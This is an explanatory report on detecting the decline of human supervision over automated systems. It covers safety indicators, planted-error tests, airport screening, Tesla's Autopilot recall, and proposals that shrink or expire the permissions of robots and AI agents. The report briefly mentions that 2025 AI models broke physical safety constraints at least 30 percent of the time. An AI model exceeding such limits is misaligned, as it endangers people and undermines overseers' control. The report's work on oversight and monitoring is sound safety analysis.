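| US vehicles | The maker's design and label, with no federal approval by level | The maker's; NHTSA can seek a recall but does not assign levels | For a defect: crashes, complaints and tests that show unreasonable risk, including from foreseeable misuse | The maker reports defects and certain crashes |
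| Vehicles under UN Regulation 171 | The approved design, always with a supervising driver | The maker's, by modifying the type; the authority decides what follows | Documents, tests and data from cars in use | The maker notifies changes and serious crashes and reports yearly |
| US medical devices | Intended use, judged by the maker's conduct | The maker's, through claims, design or manner of sale | Labels, advertising, statements and design, but not knowledge of off-label use alone | The maker decides whether a change needs a submission, and reports serious harm |
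| EU AI Act | The provider's stated purpose, compared with a list | The provider's, or that of anyone who changes the purpose or substantially modifies the system | Instructions, sales material and technical documentation | The provider monitors and reports incidents; the deploying organisation monitors and informs the provider |

Suppose that people catch 90 percent of a system's errors when it goes on sale and 40 percent two years later, so that six times as many get through. The maker has changed neither the code nor its claims. This alone does not put the system in a different class in any of the four regimes, and in most cases it does not require anyone to file a report. There are two partial exceptions. An approval authority in Europe could question whether the maker's measures against misuse still work, and an organisation that uses a high-risk AI system could be in breach of its duty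 of oversight. Both would first have to find out that the detection rate had dropped, and if they do not, the first event that requires action is likely to be an injury.

### Whether use should decide the class

Some would close this gap by classifying systems according to how people use them. One reason is that the safety argument depends on people supervising the system, so it fails once most of them have stopped paying attention, no matter whose fault that is. A manual that requires supervision does not protect bystanders from a car that nobody is supervising.

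Classifying systems by design also gives carmakers a reason to stay at Level 2. A carmaker that sells a Level 3 system has to build a way to request a takeover and must expect to be held responsible for the driving until the driver responds. A competitor can sell a Level 2 system that works almost as well, let customers treat it as Level 3, and leave them responsible for the driving. Customers will rely on it this way more as it gets better at driving. There is precedent for classifying by use instead. The EU's highest court treated SCHUFA's credit score as a decision because banks nearly always followed it.

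Makers reply that they do not control their users. They can warn, monitor and lock people out, but some users will hang a weight on the steering wheel or hold a photograph in front of the camera to fool the monitoring. A class based on use would also vary from one user to the next, and even from day to day, as it would have for the Tesla at Mountain View. A maker has to know before the sale which tests to run and which duties it will have. Neither the maker nor its insurer can plan around a class that depends on what thousands of users do afterwards.

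Classifying systems by use could also discourage makers from collecting evidence. If a company's knowledge that doctors skim the scans were enough to put its system in a stricter class, its lawyers might advise it to stop logging reading times. FDA's rule on knowledge avoids this, but it also lets a company look at such logs and do nothing.

The reply is convincing against automatic reclassification. It is less convincing as a reason for makers to have no duty at all when supervision declines, because makers have more influence over users than it implies. Tesla tightened its monitoring, changed a name and cut a speed margin within months of European governments making their support depend on these changes. A carmaker with a camera in the cabin can also see much of what its customers do, whereas SCHUFA could not see what happened inside a bank. General Motors had no control over its truck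 owners, but the court still expected it to allow for what they would predictably load onto the trucks.

A compromise would keep the class tied to design, so that everyone knows the rules at the time of sale, but require a new assessment if supervision fell below the level the maker assumed in its safety argument. Makers would have to state that level as a number, which few do now. They would also need a way to measure supervision that does not count a bored driver as attentive just because his eyes are on the road.

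## How regulators and developers could detect the change

To state the assumed level of supervision as a number, a maker has to decide what to count. "The driver must remain attentive" does not specify this. A measurable version might say that when the car starts to leave its lane by mistake, the driver steers back within two seconds at least 90 percent of the time. Before approval, the maker would measure how often ordinary customers, not its own test drivers, do this. It would record the result in the safety argument next to the car's error rate, and keep measuring after the sale.

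Measuring how careful drivers are before approval matters as much as measuring it later. If a maker first measures it three years after launch and finds drivers less careful than the approval assumed, it can't tell whether their care has declined since launch or was that low from the start.

### From an assumption to an indicator

Engineers who work on self-driving vehicles already have a format for such checks. UL 4600, a safety standard for autonomous products, requires safety performance indicators. *A More Precise Definition for ANSI/UL 4600 Safety Performance Indicators (SPIs)* (2021) defines an indicator as a measured quantity with a threshold that tests a particular claim in the safety case. If the measurement is on the wrong side of the threshold, the claim is false and the safety case needs repair. Whether a camera that misses 1 percent of pedestrians is good enough depends on the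 car's other sensors, so the miss rate is not an indicator until someone sets a limit for it. Some violations are visible only in data from a whole fleet. If the safety case allows one crash of a certain type per 100 million kilometres, a single crash does not necessarily violate it.

Denney and Pai (2024), in *Reconciling Safety Measurement and Dynamic Assurance*, add a third element, the exposure, which is the amount of use over which to count. For a program that marks suspected bleeds on brain scans, an indicator for the radiologist's part of the work could look like this:

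| Element | Example |
|---|---|
| Claim in the safety case | Radiologists notice most of the bleeds that the program misses |
| Metric | Share of those bleeds that appear in the radiologist's report |
| Threshold | At least 80 percent |
| Exposure | Each half-year, in each hospital |

Denney and Pai describe "practical drift", a system's gradual departure, in operation, from its approved level of risk. Their example is an aircraft that uses a camera to steer itself along a runway. An operator who wants to clear the runway faster might let the aircraft stray further from the centreline before the software disengages. If nothing goes wrong, the operator sees no reason to restore the old limit, even though the safety margin has shrunk.

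Counting accidents is a slow way to detect the change. The target in the example is at most one departure from the side of the runway in a million taxi operations. If the true rate were ten times as high, there would still be a 37 percent chance of seeing no such accident in the first 100,000 operations. UL 4600 therefore requires leading indicators, which give warning before anyone is hurt, as well as lagging indicators such as crashes (Ratiu, Rohlinger and colleagues, 2024, *Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators*). A driver's response to small steering errors would be a leading indicator.

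An indicator can disprove a claim if it is violated, but staying within its limits does not prove the claim. Ratiu and colleagues suggest catching bad indicators with a second layer of monitoring, which would count losses that occurred without an earlier warning from the lower-level indicators. Tesla's check for hands on the wheel would have done badly on this measure, since the drivers in the crashes that NHTSA investigated had passed the check.

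### Safety cases that change with the evidence

In principle, engineers can connect such indicators to the assurance case so that operating data strengthen or weaken its claims. *Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases* (Abeywickrama, Fisher and colleagues, 2025) describes a scheme in which software monitors the assumptions behind each claim. If an assumption fails, or confidence in a claim drops below a set value such as 0.95, the software reopens the claim and someone has to supply new evidence. The paper demonstrates only the design stage, using an illustrative robot that inspects a nuclear store. Denney and Pai's runway aircraft is also an illustrative example.

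Laxman, Jiby and colleagues (2025) report in *From Uncertainty Representation to Safety Performance Monitoring for Operational Safety Assurance* that engineers call assurance cases "living documents" but in practice treat them as nearly static. The researchers know of no widely used method for choosing safety performance indicators. In October 2026, Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, in *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, still listed certification over a system's whole life as a research challenge.

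Combining old and new results can also hide drift. *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments* (2026) describes an earlier approach that starts from a prior estimate and revises it with counts from operation. If people caught 160 of 200 errors (80 percent) in tests before approval and 10 of 20 (50 percent) in a later check, pooling the results gives 170 of 220, or 77 percent, which is close to the original rate. But pooling assumes that the rate has stayed the same, when it may have changed. Evidence of how well people catch errors should therefore carry less weight as it ages. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) includes recency among the qualities that field data need.

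Airlines have long used indicators in real operations. Aurora, which runs driverless trucks in the United States, also uses them and names several in its *Driverless Safety Report* (2025), including hard braking. A single hard stop may be the right response to a surprise, but a rising rate prompts an investigation. In 2026, Edge Case, a safety consultancy, audited Aurora's safety case for three months, checked a sample of its claims, and called it "actively maintained". Aurora hired Edge Case, and Aurora's chief executive sits on Edge Case's board, though Edge Case says he has no influence on its reports.

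Aurora's published examples of indicators measure the truck and the company, including system faults, reaction times and maintenance results. None concerns a supervising driver, because the trucks don't have one. Makers of products that depend on supervision would have to develop indicators for the supervisor largely on their own.

### Signals from everyday use

Many products already record something about how people supervise them. Each signal can also change for reasons that have nothing to do with drift:

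| Setting | Signals | Another reason they might change |
|---|---|---|
| Driver assistance | Glances away from the road, time taken to respond | Different roads, or new camera software |
| Clinical decision support | Review time, override rate | Practice, or better advice |
| AI agents | Standing permissions, length of unattended runs, interruptions | Longer tasks, or users who check the result instead |
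| Pipelines | New connections and permissions, share of cases settled without review | Someone assessed the new arrangement first |

A cabin camera can measure how often and how long drivers look away, but not whether they are thinking about the road. Response time helps to show this if the maker measures it for the right events. In the IIHS trial with the Tesla Model 3, a maker that tracked only responses to warnings would have recorded an improvement, although the drivers were looking away more. Responses to mistakes that the car did not announce, such as a drift towards the lane marking, would be more informative.

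A clinician's review time is most useful as evidence when it is very short, because nobody can read a brain scan in two seconds. A long review time doesn't prove that the clinician read the scan, since a radiologist may leave it open for five minutes while on the phone.

Hospitals have begun to monitor imaging software together. *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (2026), a literature review, describes ACR Assess-AI, which tracks the performance of imaging AI at several facilities. When performance drops or disagreements appear, clinical administrators can review the cases. This is a sensible way to look for a failing model, but a poor way to tell whether radiologists are relying on the software more. If they start to defer to it, the disagreements disappear and the software appears to be getting better.

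Anthropic has published figures for agents on all three signals in the table. These figures are not yet indicators in the UL 4600 sense because they have no thresholds. A threshold for the number of users with a standing rule for shell commands, for example, would depend on how many the safety argument assumed.

Pipelines are in one respect the easiest case to detect, because a connection either exists or does not. An organisation can keep a list of every system that receives a tool's output, what each one may do with it, and who approved the link. It can also track the share of cases that end in an action without a person's review. In the benefit office, that share rose from zero to 95 percent, and anyone tracking it could have noticed the rise without interpreting the caseworker's behaviour. When several suppliers are involved, though, there may be no single company that can compile the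 list.

### Why a low override rate is ambiguous

The override rate is tempting because most software can log it and it seems to measure supervision directly. But it depends on the system's error rate as well as on the person. If people override only errors, it equals *e* × *d*, the error rate times the detection rate. Two very different workplaces can then produce nearly the same figure:

| In 10,000 outputs | Weak system, inattentive reviewer | Good system, attentive reviewer |
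|---|---|---|
| Errors | 200 (2%) | 20 (0.2%) |
| Detection rate | 10% | 90% |
| Errors overridden | 20 | 18 |
| Override rate | 0.2% | 0.18% |
| Errors that get through | 180 | 2 |

Ninety times as many errors get through in the first workplace, but its override rate is slightly higher. Overrides can also decline after an update because staff have stopped checking the output, and a manager who sees the decline might reasonably conclude that the product has improved.

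Real override rates are even harder to interpret because reviewers also reject correct outputs. If reviewers in both workplaces wrongly reject 1 percent of correct outputs, that adds about 98 overrides in the first and 100 in the second. Each workplace then has about 118 overrides, most of them reviewer mistakes.

A second expert can help tell the two cases apart by checking a random sample of the outputs that the first person accepted. In 500 accepted outputs from each workplace, she would expect about nine errors in the first and most likely none in the second. She should form her own view before seeing the software's output, or she may repeat her colleague's mistake.

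This works well for finding a bad workplace. It is much less useful for measuring how well people supervise a good system, because there are few errors to judge them by. If they missed two errors in 10,000 outputs, the expert would have to recheck about 5,000 outputs to find one.

### False weapons in real luggage

Airport security has had this problem for decades, because almost no passenger carries a bomb and a screener who has stopped paying attention could work for years without missing one. Route Fifty's *Is that a gun or just a security test?* (2000) reported that the Federal Aviation Administration would soon test screeners with Threat Image Projection, which shows them fictional weapons at random during their shifts and records their responses.

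In the usual version, software inserts a fake X-ray image of a weapon into the image of a real passenger's bag. A screener who suspects something presses a button, and the system immediately shows whether the item was fake. If it was, the screener must re-examine the bag without the fake image, since it might also contain a real weapon. A screener who misses the item also gets a message.

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2015/1998* (2015) sets out detailed rules for such systems. In the version that applied in the United Kingdom in January 2023:

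- Nothing may reveal to screeners that a false image is coming.
- Each screener logs in with a unique identifier, and the system can store individual results for at least 12 months.
- The authority regularly checks that the images are realistic and relevant.
- Where the system shows whole fictional bags, a screener should not meet the same one again within 12 months.

Screeners with higher scores on the false images were also more likely to find real prohibited items at a European airport. *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2025) compared 728 screeners' results on almost 1.2 million false images, shown over four years, with 1,184 covert tests in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through the checkpoint.

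But the scores were too high. Screeners found 79 percent of the items in the covert tests and a larger share of the false images. This may be partly because some of the images look wrong, so a screener could do well by learning to recognise bad images instead of weapons. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (2022), 51 screeners rated 600 of the images and judged that 34 percent had a visible flaw or showed an unrealistic scene, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. The share was 65 percent for items projected onto loose belongings in a tray and 8 percent for items projected onto bags.

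A planted test is therefore better at detecting a change than at measuring the true detection rate, as long as its difficulty stays the same. At the airport that Buser and colleagues studied, scores rose over the four years. The screeners may have improved, or they may have become familiar with the images, and the data are consistent with both explanations.

### A test with 20 planted errors

The same method could work for clinical software or an AI agent. Suppose the safety argument relies on reviewers catching 80 percent of errors. The hospital or developer plants 20 errors and counts how many the reviewers catch. If the rate is still 80 percent, they should catch about 16, though chance alone will sometimes produce 14 or 18. A reasonable rule is to flag the result if they catch 12 or fewer.

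The chance of a false alarm is the probability of catching at most 12 when the true rate is still 0.8:

P(*X* ≤ 12) = Σ C(20, *k*) × 0.8^*k* × 0.2^(20 − *k*), summed from *k* = 0 to 12

C(20, *k*) is the number of ways to choose which *k* of the 20 errors people catch. The sum comes to about 0.03. Replacing 0.8 and 0.2 with other rates gives the chance that the test will flag a real decline:

| True detection rate | Chance of 12 or fewer catches |
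|---|---|
| 80% (as assured) | 3% |
| 70% | 23% |
| 60% | 58% |
| 50% | 87% |

Twenty planted errors are enough to detect a collapse in the catch rate but not a moderate decline. When people catch only 70 percent of errors, they miss 50 percent more errors than the safety argument allowed, and the test fails to detect this about three times in four. Raising the flagging limit to 13 catches would detect a fall to 50 percent about 94 percent of the time but nearly triple the false alarms, to 9 percent. Planting 100 errors and flagging 72 or fewer catches works better, because it keeps false alarms at about 3 percent and raises the chance of detecting a fall to 70 percent from about one in four to about 70 percent.

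Repeating the test also adds false alarms. A department that runs the 20-error test every month has about a one-in-three chance of at least one false alarm in a year, even if nothing changes, so it makes sense to test again after a single flag before drawing conclusions.

The number of test items needed also depends on whom the test is assessing. Buser and colleagues found that each screener needs to see roughly 100 false images before scores are reliable enough to give a first indication of who performs better. More images are needed if the scores have consequences for the individual, such as compulsory retraining. Twenty errors are too few to rank staff, and a manager who used twenty to test 100 careful people would wrongly flag about three.

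Spreading the errors over a whole department avoids judging individuals, but it can hide doctors who catch none. If 16 of 20 doctors catch everything, four catch nothing, and each is given one error, the department will catch a reassuring 80 percent. A hospital could look for those four by giving each doctor several errors over a longer period.

Planting enough errors may take a long time. The airport put false images into 2.9 percent of bags, and at that rate it takes about 690 outputs to plant 20 errors. A hospital that would accept only one planted error in 500 cases would need 10,000 cases.

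### Harm, deception and awareness

A missed false image at an airport endangers nobody, because there is no gun. In other settings, someone has to make sure that a planted error has no real effects. When Anthropic showed dangerous commands to hired testers, nothing dangerous ran. A hospital could hold back the result of a planted case until the software had revealed the error and the doctor had corrected the record. Even then, the delay to the patient would make planted errors hard to justify in an emergency. Archived cases mixed into the ordinary worklist would be safer, if they looked like current ones.

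Planted errors are hardest to use in cars, because a maker could not responsibly make a customer's car steer towards a barrier to see whether the driver reacts. They should be confined to a test track or simulator, where the driver knows that something may happen. On public roads, the maker has to rely on how drivers respond to the small errors the car makes on its own.

Planting errors also deceives the people being tested. Airports tell screeners that the system exists but not when it will act, and doctors and engineers should, it seems, be told at least as much. The tests could also reduce trust in the product. Doctors who know that the software sometimes gives deliberately wrong advice may start to reject correct advice. To detect this, a hospital would need to count the correct recommendations that doctors turn down as well as the errors they catch.

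People who expect a test usually pay more attention, so the test overstates how well they normally perform. Airports benefit from this extra attention by regularly showing screeners false images of threats during their ordinary work. People are worse at finding things that rarely occur, as Buser and colleagues note, and the false images make threats less rare and give screeners feedback. Because the images appear continually, screeners are tested under their normal working conditions. If a hospital planted errors for only one month a year, its doctors would be most suspicious during that month, and the results would reveal little about how they work the rest of the year.

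Screeners who get all their practice from false images may get into the habit of assuming, wrongly, that a bag is safe once the system indicates that no false image is present. This is one reason Buser and colleagues want airports to continue covert tests with real objects.

### Watching normal flights

Airlines also look for drift without planting tests. In a Line Operations Safety Audit, trained observers sit in the spare cockpit seat on scheduled flights and record what the crew has to deal with and how it responds. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN agency for aviation, published a manual, *Line Operations Safety Audit (LOSA)*, in 2002. FAA (2006) guidance lists ten characteristics an airline's programme must have to count as such an audit.

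The method grew out of research at the University of Texas. Klinect, Murray and colleagues (2003) describe its premise that crews make errors and meet threats such as bad weather every day, and that what matters is how they manage them. An observer on a normal flight also sees the errors that the crew caught, which crash files mostly leave out.

An observer might also notice a habit before it has consequences, such as a pilot confirming a setting without looking at it. The FAA describes the audits as a predictive way to identify hazards, and ICAO treats the data as a diagnosis of an airline's strengths and weaknesses more than those of its individual pilots.

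People behave differently when someone is watching. FAA's *General Questions* acknowledges this but says that employees soon return to normal when the observers are their peers. Colleagues also know the work well enough to judge what is unusual. In the same way, a radiologist could sit in on another hospital's reading sessions, or an engineer could watch a volunteer use a coding agent. Drivers have no natural equivalent to peer observers. A stranger in the passenger seat strongly reminds them to watch the road, so the thousands of customer ride-alongs behind the Dutch approval of FSD may be poor evidence of how drivers behave alone. Filming volunteers for several weeks, as IIHS did, seems a better substitute.

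Observation is expensive and reveals few errors. If a program makes one error in 1,000 outputs and a doctor reviews 200 a day, an observer will see about one error in a working week, which is too few to estimate how often the doctor catches them. A week is long enough, however, to see whether the doctor opens the files.

### Missing crashes and disputed statistics

Regulators need data to use any of these methods, and even crash data are incomplete. When it closed its Autopilot investigation, NHTSA found that Tesla does not know about every crash involving the system, including some severe ones. A car can report a crash only if it has a mobile connection and its antenna survives. Even then, Tesla mostly receives data on crashes that set off an airbag, a seat-belt tensioner or the device that lifts the bonnet to protect pedestrians. Such crashes are a minority of those that police record.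 NHTSA's investigators found crashes with Autopilot on that the cars had not reported to Tesla.

Most of the other carmakers that NHTSA asked had less data and relied mainly on customers to report crashes, which they then followed up. A simple comparison of crash counts could therefore make the company with the best data look the most dangerous, so NHTSA did not rely on the counts alone.

Tesla's public statistics are also disputed for other reasons. In a June 2026 letter to NHTSA (Senator Markey's office, 2026), Senators Edward Markey and Richard Blumenthal called them misleading, relying largely on reporting by Reuters. They wrote that Tesla had compared its own airbag crashes with national figures for crashes in which a vehicle needed towing, a broader category, so the comparison favours Tesla.

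The senators also objected that Tesla counts a crash as involving FSD only if the system was on at impact or within the previous five seconds, while NHTSA's reporting order uses 30 seconds. If FSD steers into danger and the driver takes over six seconds before the crash, Tesla's figures leave the crash out. The drawback of a long window is that it includes crashes the driver caused after taking over. But a five-second window excludes some late, unsuccessful takeovers, which are among the most valuable cases for studying supervision.

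NHTSA could not settle the argument from the crash reports it collects, because its order does not require companies to say how many cars they operate or how far those cars drive. Without those figures, it cannot calculate a crash rate. NHTSA fairly describes the order as a way to detect defects early, not to rank companies. The senators want NHTSA to require companies to report mileage, road type and incidents that did not end in a crash. Even then, companies would not have to report how often drivers look away or how many of the car's errors they correct.

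### Privacy and control of the data

The data that would reveal drift are mostly records of people at work or in their own cars. A camera that detects whether a driver is watching the road can also record who else is in the car. A hospital can use review times to check whether its staffing is adequate or to discipline the slowest doctor. Some airports already reward or penalise screeners according to their scores on false images.

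Makers can make monitoring less intrusive. A car could calculate the share of time its driver looked away and send a monthly figure instead of video. A hospital could report results by department, but more aggregation makes it easier to overlook the few people who never check anything. Penalties also encourage evasion. If a hospital penalizes reviews shorter than 30 seconds, some doctors will open the file and wait, and the log will show careful reviews that never took place.

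The larger obstacle is that the company selling the system usually holds most of the evidence and has a commercial interest in what that evidence shows. The senators complained that Tesla redacts details of FSD crashes from NHTSA's public files as confidential business information. Anthropic has been more open about how people use its agent, but it chose what to measure and publish.

Airports divide the work differently. The operator runs the test and keeps the results, the authority checks that the false images are realistic, and the company that built the X-ray machine does not grade the screeners.

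## What can be done once the change is found

Suppose a test with planted errors shows that the radiologists at one hospital now catch half of the bleeds their software misses, although the safety argument was based on 80 percent. The hospital could try to restore the supervision, for example by hiding the software's marks until each radiologist has recorded her own reading. It could restrict the software to daytime shifts, when a colleague is free to read the same scans. Or it could ask for a new assessment based on a detection rate of 50 percent, and keep using the software as it does now if it is safe enough at that rate.

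Restoring supervision requires a second test to show that the detection rate has gone back up. Restricting the software requires a safe way to manage without it. A new assessment requires evidence from people who supervise the software as little as the real users do.

Improving both the software and the radiologists' checking may also work. The radiologists used to miss 20 percent of the errors and now miss 50 percent, so the software would have to make 60 percent fewer errors to keep the harm rate where it was. If the developer has only halved the errors since the approval, the radiologists would also have to catch 60 percent of them instead of 50.

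### The Autopilot recall

In December 2023, Tesla recalled about two million cars to try to restore driver supervision. NHTSA had found in investigation EA22-002 that weak checks on drivers led to avoidable crashes, and it discussed this with Tesla in meetings that ended on 4 December. Tesla decided on the recall the next day, according to its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23V-838* (2023). It did so to resolve the investigation, "while not concurring with the agency's analysis". Tesla had found only nine warranty claims that might be related to the problem, whereas NHTSA had 467 relevant crashes, so warranty records would have been a poor way to detect it.

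The remedy was a software update. NHTSA's *Information Request ID RQ24009* (2024), a letter to Tesla, describes its five parts:

| Problem | Tesla's change | Limit of the change |
|---|---|---|
| Drivers switch off the steering by accident and don't notice | An option to start Autopilot with one pull instead of two. With it on, an accidental override also cancels cruise control, so the car slows noticeably | Off by default in cars already on the road, and drivers can turn it off again |
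| Drivers use Autopilot off the highway | Stricter attention checks near traffic controls | Drivers can still use Autopilot there |
| Drivers disengage as soon as Autopilot is on | More monitoring in the first moments | Tesla later changed its sensitivity |
| Drivers stop paying attention | A one-week suspension after three or five forced disengagements, depending on the cabin camera | Each forced disengagement takes three strikes |
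| Alerts are easy to overlook | Larger text, higher on the screen | Model 3 and Model Y only |

A driver gets a strike for letting an alert escalate or for needing frequent warnings, and must collect at least nine strikes, or 15 in some cars, before losing Autopilot for a week. This suspension is the only part of the remedy that takes the system away, and the rest depends on drivers responding to a change in the car.

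NHTSA opened an inquiry into the remedy, RQ24009, on 25 April 2024, the day it closed EA22-002. NHTSA's *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (2024) counts 20 crashes in cars that already had the update, with no reported injuries. Nine were frontal crashes, six happened on slippery roads, and five followed an accidental steering override, so all three types of crash from the earlier investigation had continued. But no remedy would prevent every crash, and NHTSA did not yet have the mileage data to tell whether these crashes had become rarer.

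In its own test with the cabin camera covered, NHTSA found no difference in when the warnings started before and after the update. Its testers could also turn off the one-pull option while driving. Philip Koopman, who studies automated vehicle safety at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2024) that he "struggled to believe" much analysis showed the fixes would improve safety.

NHTSA asked Tesla for that analysis, including any tests with human participants and any prediction of how many crashes each fix would prevent. It also asked for weekly mileage with and without the remedy. Tesla's update reached cars at different times, so NHTSA could use these figures to compare updated and older software in the same weeks. But owners who install updates promptly may be more careful drivers, so NHTSA would also need to compare the same cars before and after the update.

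NHTSA does not appear to have published a conclusion, more than two and a half years after it opened the inquiry. Tesla requested confidentiality for its entire first reply, according to NHTSA's *Notice of Confidential Response to Information Request sent to Tesla* (2024). By the end of 2025, 2,007,492 of the 2,031,220 recalled cars (98.8 percent) had received the remedy, according to NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026). That figure measures only how widely Tesla distributed the software, and drivers could still be as inattentive as before.

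In January 2026 Tesla stopped including Autosteer as standard on new cars, leaving only cruise control (Electrek, 2026). Buyers who want the car to steer now have to pay for it. Electrek attributed the change to weak demand and profits, so it was not a safety restriction. Hill and Parkinson (2026), in *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes*, describe new reports to NHTSA and question how much the public can learn from the redacted records. Without mileage or details of the drivers' behaviour, three crashes cannot show whether the 2023 remedy works.

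### Reminders and lockouts

Other evidence suggests that reminders change the measured behaviour more than they change attention. The Tesla drivers in the IIHS trial, for example, got better at responding to warnings but also looked away more. Many of the crashes in EA22-002 happened after Tesla introduced its earlier lockout, which lasted only for the rest of the drive, though nobody knows how many more there would have been without it.

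A one-week suspension might work better because drivers lose something they value, and for long enough to be a nuisance. NHTSA asked Tesla for the dates of every car's strikes and suspensions, which would allow a comparison of drivers' strikes before and after a suspension. Even a large drop in strikes would be hard to interpret, because drivers get suspended after an unusually bad period and many would improve anyway, while others might only learn to satisfy the monitor. The drop would be more convincing if drivers also responded faster to the car's unannounced steering errors.

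Reminders did better in the medical trial that gave physicians a traffic-light rating of each recommendation. The ratings showed physicians which advice to doubt, while a hands-on-wheel warning comes whether or not the car is about to make a mistake. A car could give similar signals only if it could detect when it was likely to make an error.

### Permissions that shrink or expire

If supervision can't be restored, or nobody knows whether it has been, the system can be restricted until someone finds out. Several designs from 2026 would make this automatic. Eide and Holt (2026), in *ARC*, propose one for robots in workplaces such as hospitals and warehouses. Both work at Wybe Labs, a company that wrote the proposal's certification tests and permit rules.

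Under ARC, each permission, or "grant", covers one robot, one type of task and one site. Autonomy ranges from A0 (remote control) to A5 (no supervision or limits), and no robot can yet qualify for A5. In the main example, a robot that delivers meals in a care home starts at A2, where staff supervise it. To reach A3, it has to meet four conditions:

- at least 400 supervised hours on that task at that site
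- at most 0.25 interventions per 100 hours because of something the robot did
- at least 98 percent on a measure of how reliably it follows the prescribed steps when something goes wrong, such as putting down what it holds and calling for help
- no unresolved injury or near miss

If the robot later fails to meet the conditions for keeping its grant, the grant is suspended and the robot's autonomy drops one level without anyone having to decide. A minor injury or near miss also suspends the grant, and a serious injury revokes it.

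The second condition allows only one intervention in 400 hours. A robot that needed intervention twice as often as permitted would still pass a 400-hour trial by chance about 41 percent of the time, and one exactly at the limit would fail about 26 percent of the time. Eide and Holt acknowledge that they have not validated their thresholds and want to revise them with data from real use.

A larger problem is that the number of interventions also depends on the supervisor. A supervisor who has stopped watching will never intervene, so the robot could be given more autonomy because nobody was supervising it. Planting errors for the supervisor to catch would show whether they are still watching.

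Automatic demotion from A3 to A2 has a related weakness, because it gives the supervisor more to do. This makes sense if the robot has got worse, but it achieves little if the supervisor had stopped doing the work. In that case the restriction has to limit the robot directly, for example by keeping it out of corridors with residents in them.

The follow-up paper, Eide and Holt (2026), in *ARC-2*, ties a robot's permission to how far it has moved from its certified behaviour. If *B* is the range of states covered by the certificate and *S*(*t*) is the robot's state at time *t*, the deviation is

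Δ(*t*) = the distance from *S*(*t*) to the nearest point in *B*

Suppose the certificate requires the robot to stay at least 50 cm from residents, and the permitted deviation is 5 cm. If the logs show the robot passing at 42 cm, a deviation of 8 cm, its scope shrinks automatically. If the robot does well, its scope grows only after a person confirms that the improvement is real, because a mistaken restriction is easier to undo than an injury.

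A change in a system's surroundings can make its certificate outdated even though the system still complies with it. If a care home rebuilds its corridors, for example, a robot that behaves exactly as before may no longer be safe, so its certificate needs revision.

A real robot has many measurements in different units, and Eide and Holt have not settled how to combine them. Their measurements cover the model, the robot's abilities, its performance and its environment, but not how well people supervise it. The deviation could therefore stay at zero even if supervisors drifted as the Volvo drivers did in the IIHS and MIT trial. A site could add its own measure, such as how quickly staff respond when the robot requests help.

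For AI agents, Feng and colleagues propose certificates that set a maximum level of autonomy. The developer gives an independent body a working copy of the agent and an "autonomy case", an argument that the agent will behave at a certain level and no higher. The body then runs its own tests. In one procedure, the agent first works alone, and a standby user then gives it more help each round until it succeeds often enough. The least help it needs determines its level.

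A certificate covers a particular model, set of tools and environment, and the developer has to renew it if any of these change, for example if the agent gains access to a database. Minor updates could go through a faster renewal based on the previous approval, so a series of them could still add up to a large change. The tests also rely on a standby user who helps whenever the agent asks, so they would not measure how much help a tired user gives.

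*AI Deployment Authorisation* (Saparning, 2026) proposes adding an expiry date to approval certificates. The certificates would also list conditions, such as a mandatory human veto, and could be suspended after a serious incident. With an expiry date, reassessment happens even if nobody has noticed any drift. Under a one-year certificate, reassessment would come too late for drivers whose attention declines within a month, but it would limit how long the decline could go unexamined.

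None of these designs has been tried. ARC draws on a test in which leading AI models from 2025 broke physical safety constraints at least 30 percent of the time. That result supports limits on robots, but it is not evidence that suspending grants would make them safer. Eide and Holt say the most important gap in ARC-2 is that it has not been tested on real or simulated data. Tesla's one-week suspension is closer to a real example, but its results are not public.

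### A smaller human role, tested first

Swedish researchers tested a smaller role for radiologists in breast cancer screening before relying on it. Normally, two radiologists read each mammogram. In a randomised trial of about 106,000 women, AI software first estimated the risk of cancer in half of the examinations. One radiologist then read most of these, and two read the ones with the highest risk.

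*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening...* (Gommers and colleagues, January 2026) reports that screening with AI detected 80.5 percent of cancers, compared with 73.8 percent for two radiologists without it. Screening with AI therefore missed about a quarter fewer cancers, and it caused no more false alarms. Interim results had shown a 44 percent cut in the radiologists' reading workload, according to ecancer's January 2026 report on the trial. For 1,000 mammograms that would each have been read twice, this means about 1,120 readings instead of 2,000.

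The researchers also counted cancers that doctors diagnosed between screenings, including some that the radiologists and the software had both missed. Cancers diagnosed between screenings were 12 percent less common with AI. That difference could be due to chance, but there was no sign that having fewer readings led to more missed cancers.

The trial measured how well the radiologists and software performed together, so it did not need separate figures for how often the software was wrong and how often the radiologists noticed. This helps explain why its result is compatible with the earlier mammography experiment, in which radiologists caught fewer than half of the wrong suggestions. People who are poor at catching a system's errors can still do better with it than without it, if it makes few errors and finds enough of what they would have missed.

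At least one radiologist still read every mammogram, so the trial does not support removing both radiologists. If radiologists later start to skim the examinations that the software rates as low risk, they will no longer be using it the way the researchers tested. Approving a higher level of autonomy sets a new assured level, and use can drift beyond that level too.

Trials like this are also slow, since it takes years for cancers to appear between screenings. A developer that updates an AI agent every few weeks could not wait that long, and the version it tested would be out of date by the time the trial ended. Anthropic's tests of auto mode were much quicker, but they did not examine how people would work with it.

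### The risks of stepping in

Taking away autonomy suddenly can be dangerous. Eide and Holt give the example of a robot that loses its permission while moving a patient from a bed to a wheelchair. Stopping immediately could cause the injury that the rule was meant to prevent. Their protocol has the robot slow down, bring the patient to a supported position and ask a qualified person to take over. If nobody comes in time, it makes a controlled stop. Only an emergency such as a collision may require cutting the power at once. They have not worked out how long each step may take. They also warn that someone who faked the monitoring signals could force robots to stop, so the monitors need protection.

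A car can wait until the driver has parked before suspending a function such as Autosteer for a week. The driver then has to steer by hand, and if he used to look at his phone with Autosteer on, he may keep doing so without it. The suspension improves safety only if he pays enough extra attention to make up for the lost help with steering. This is another reason to study how drivers behave during a suspension.

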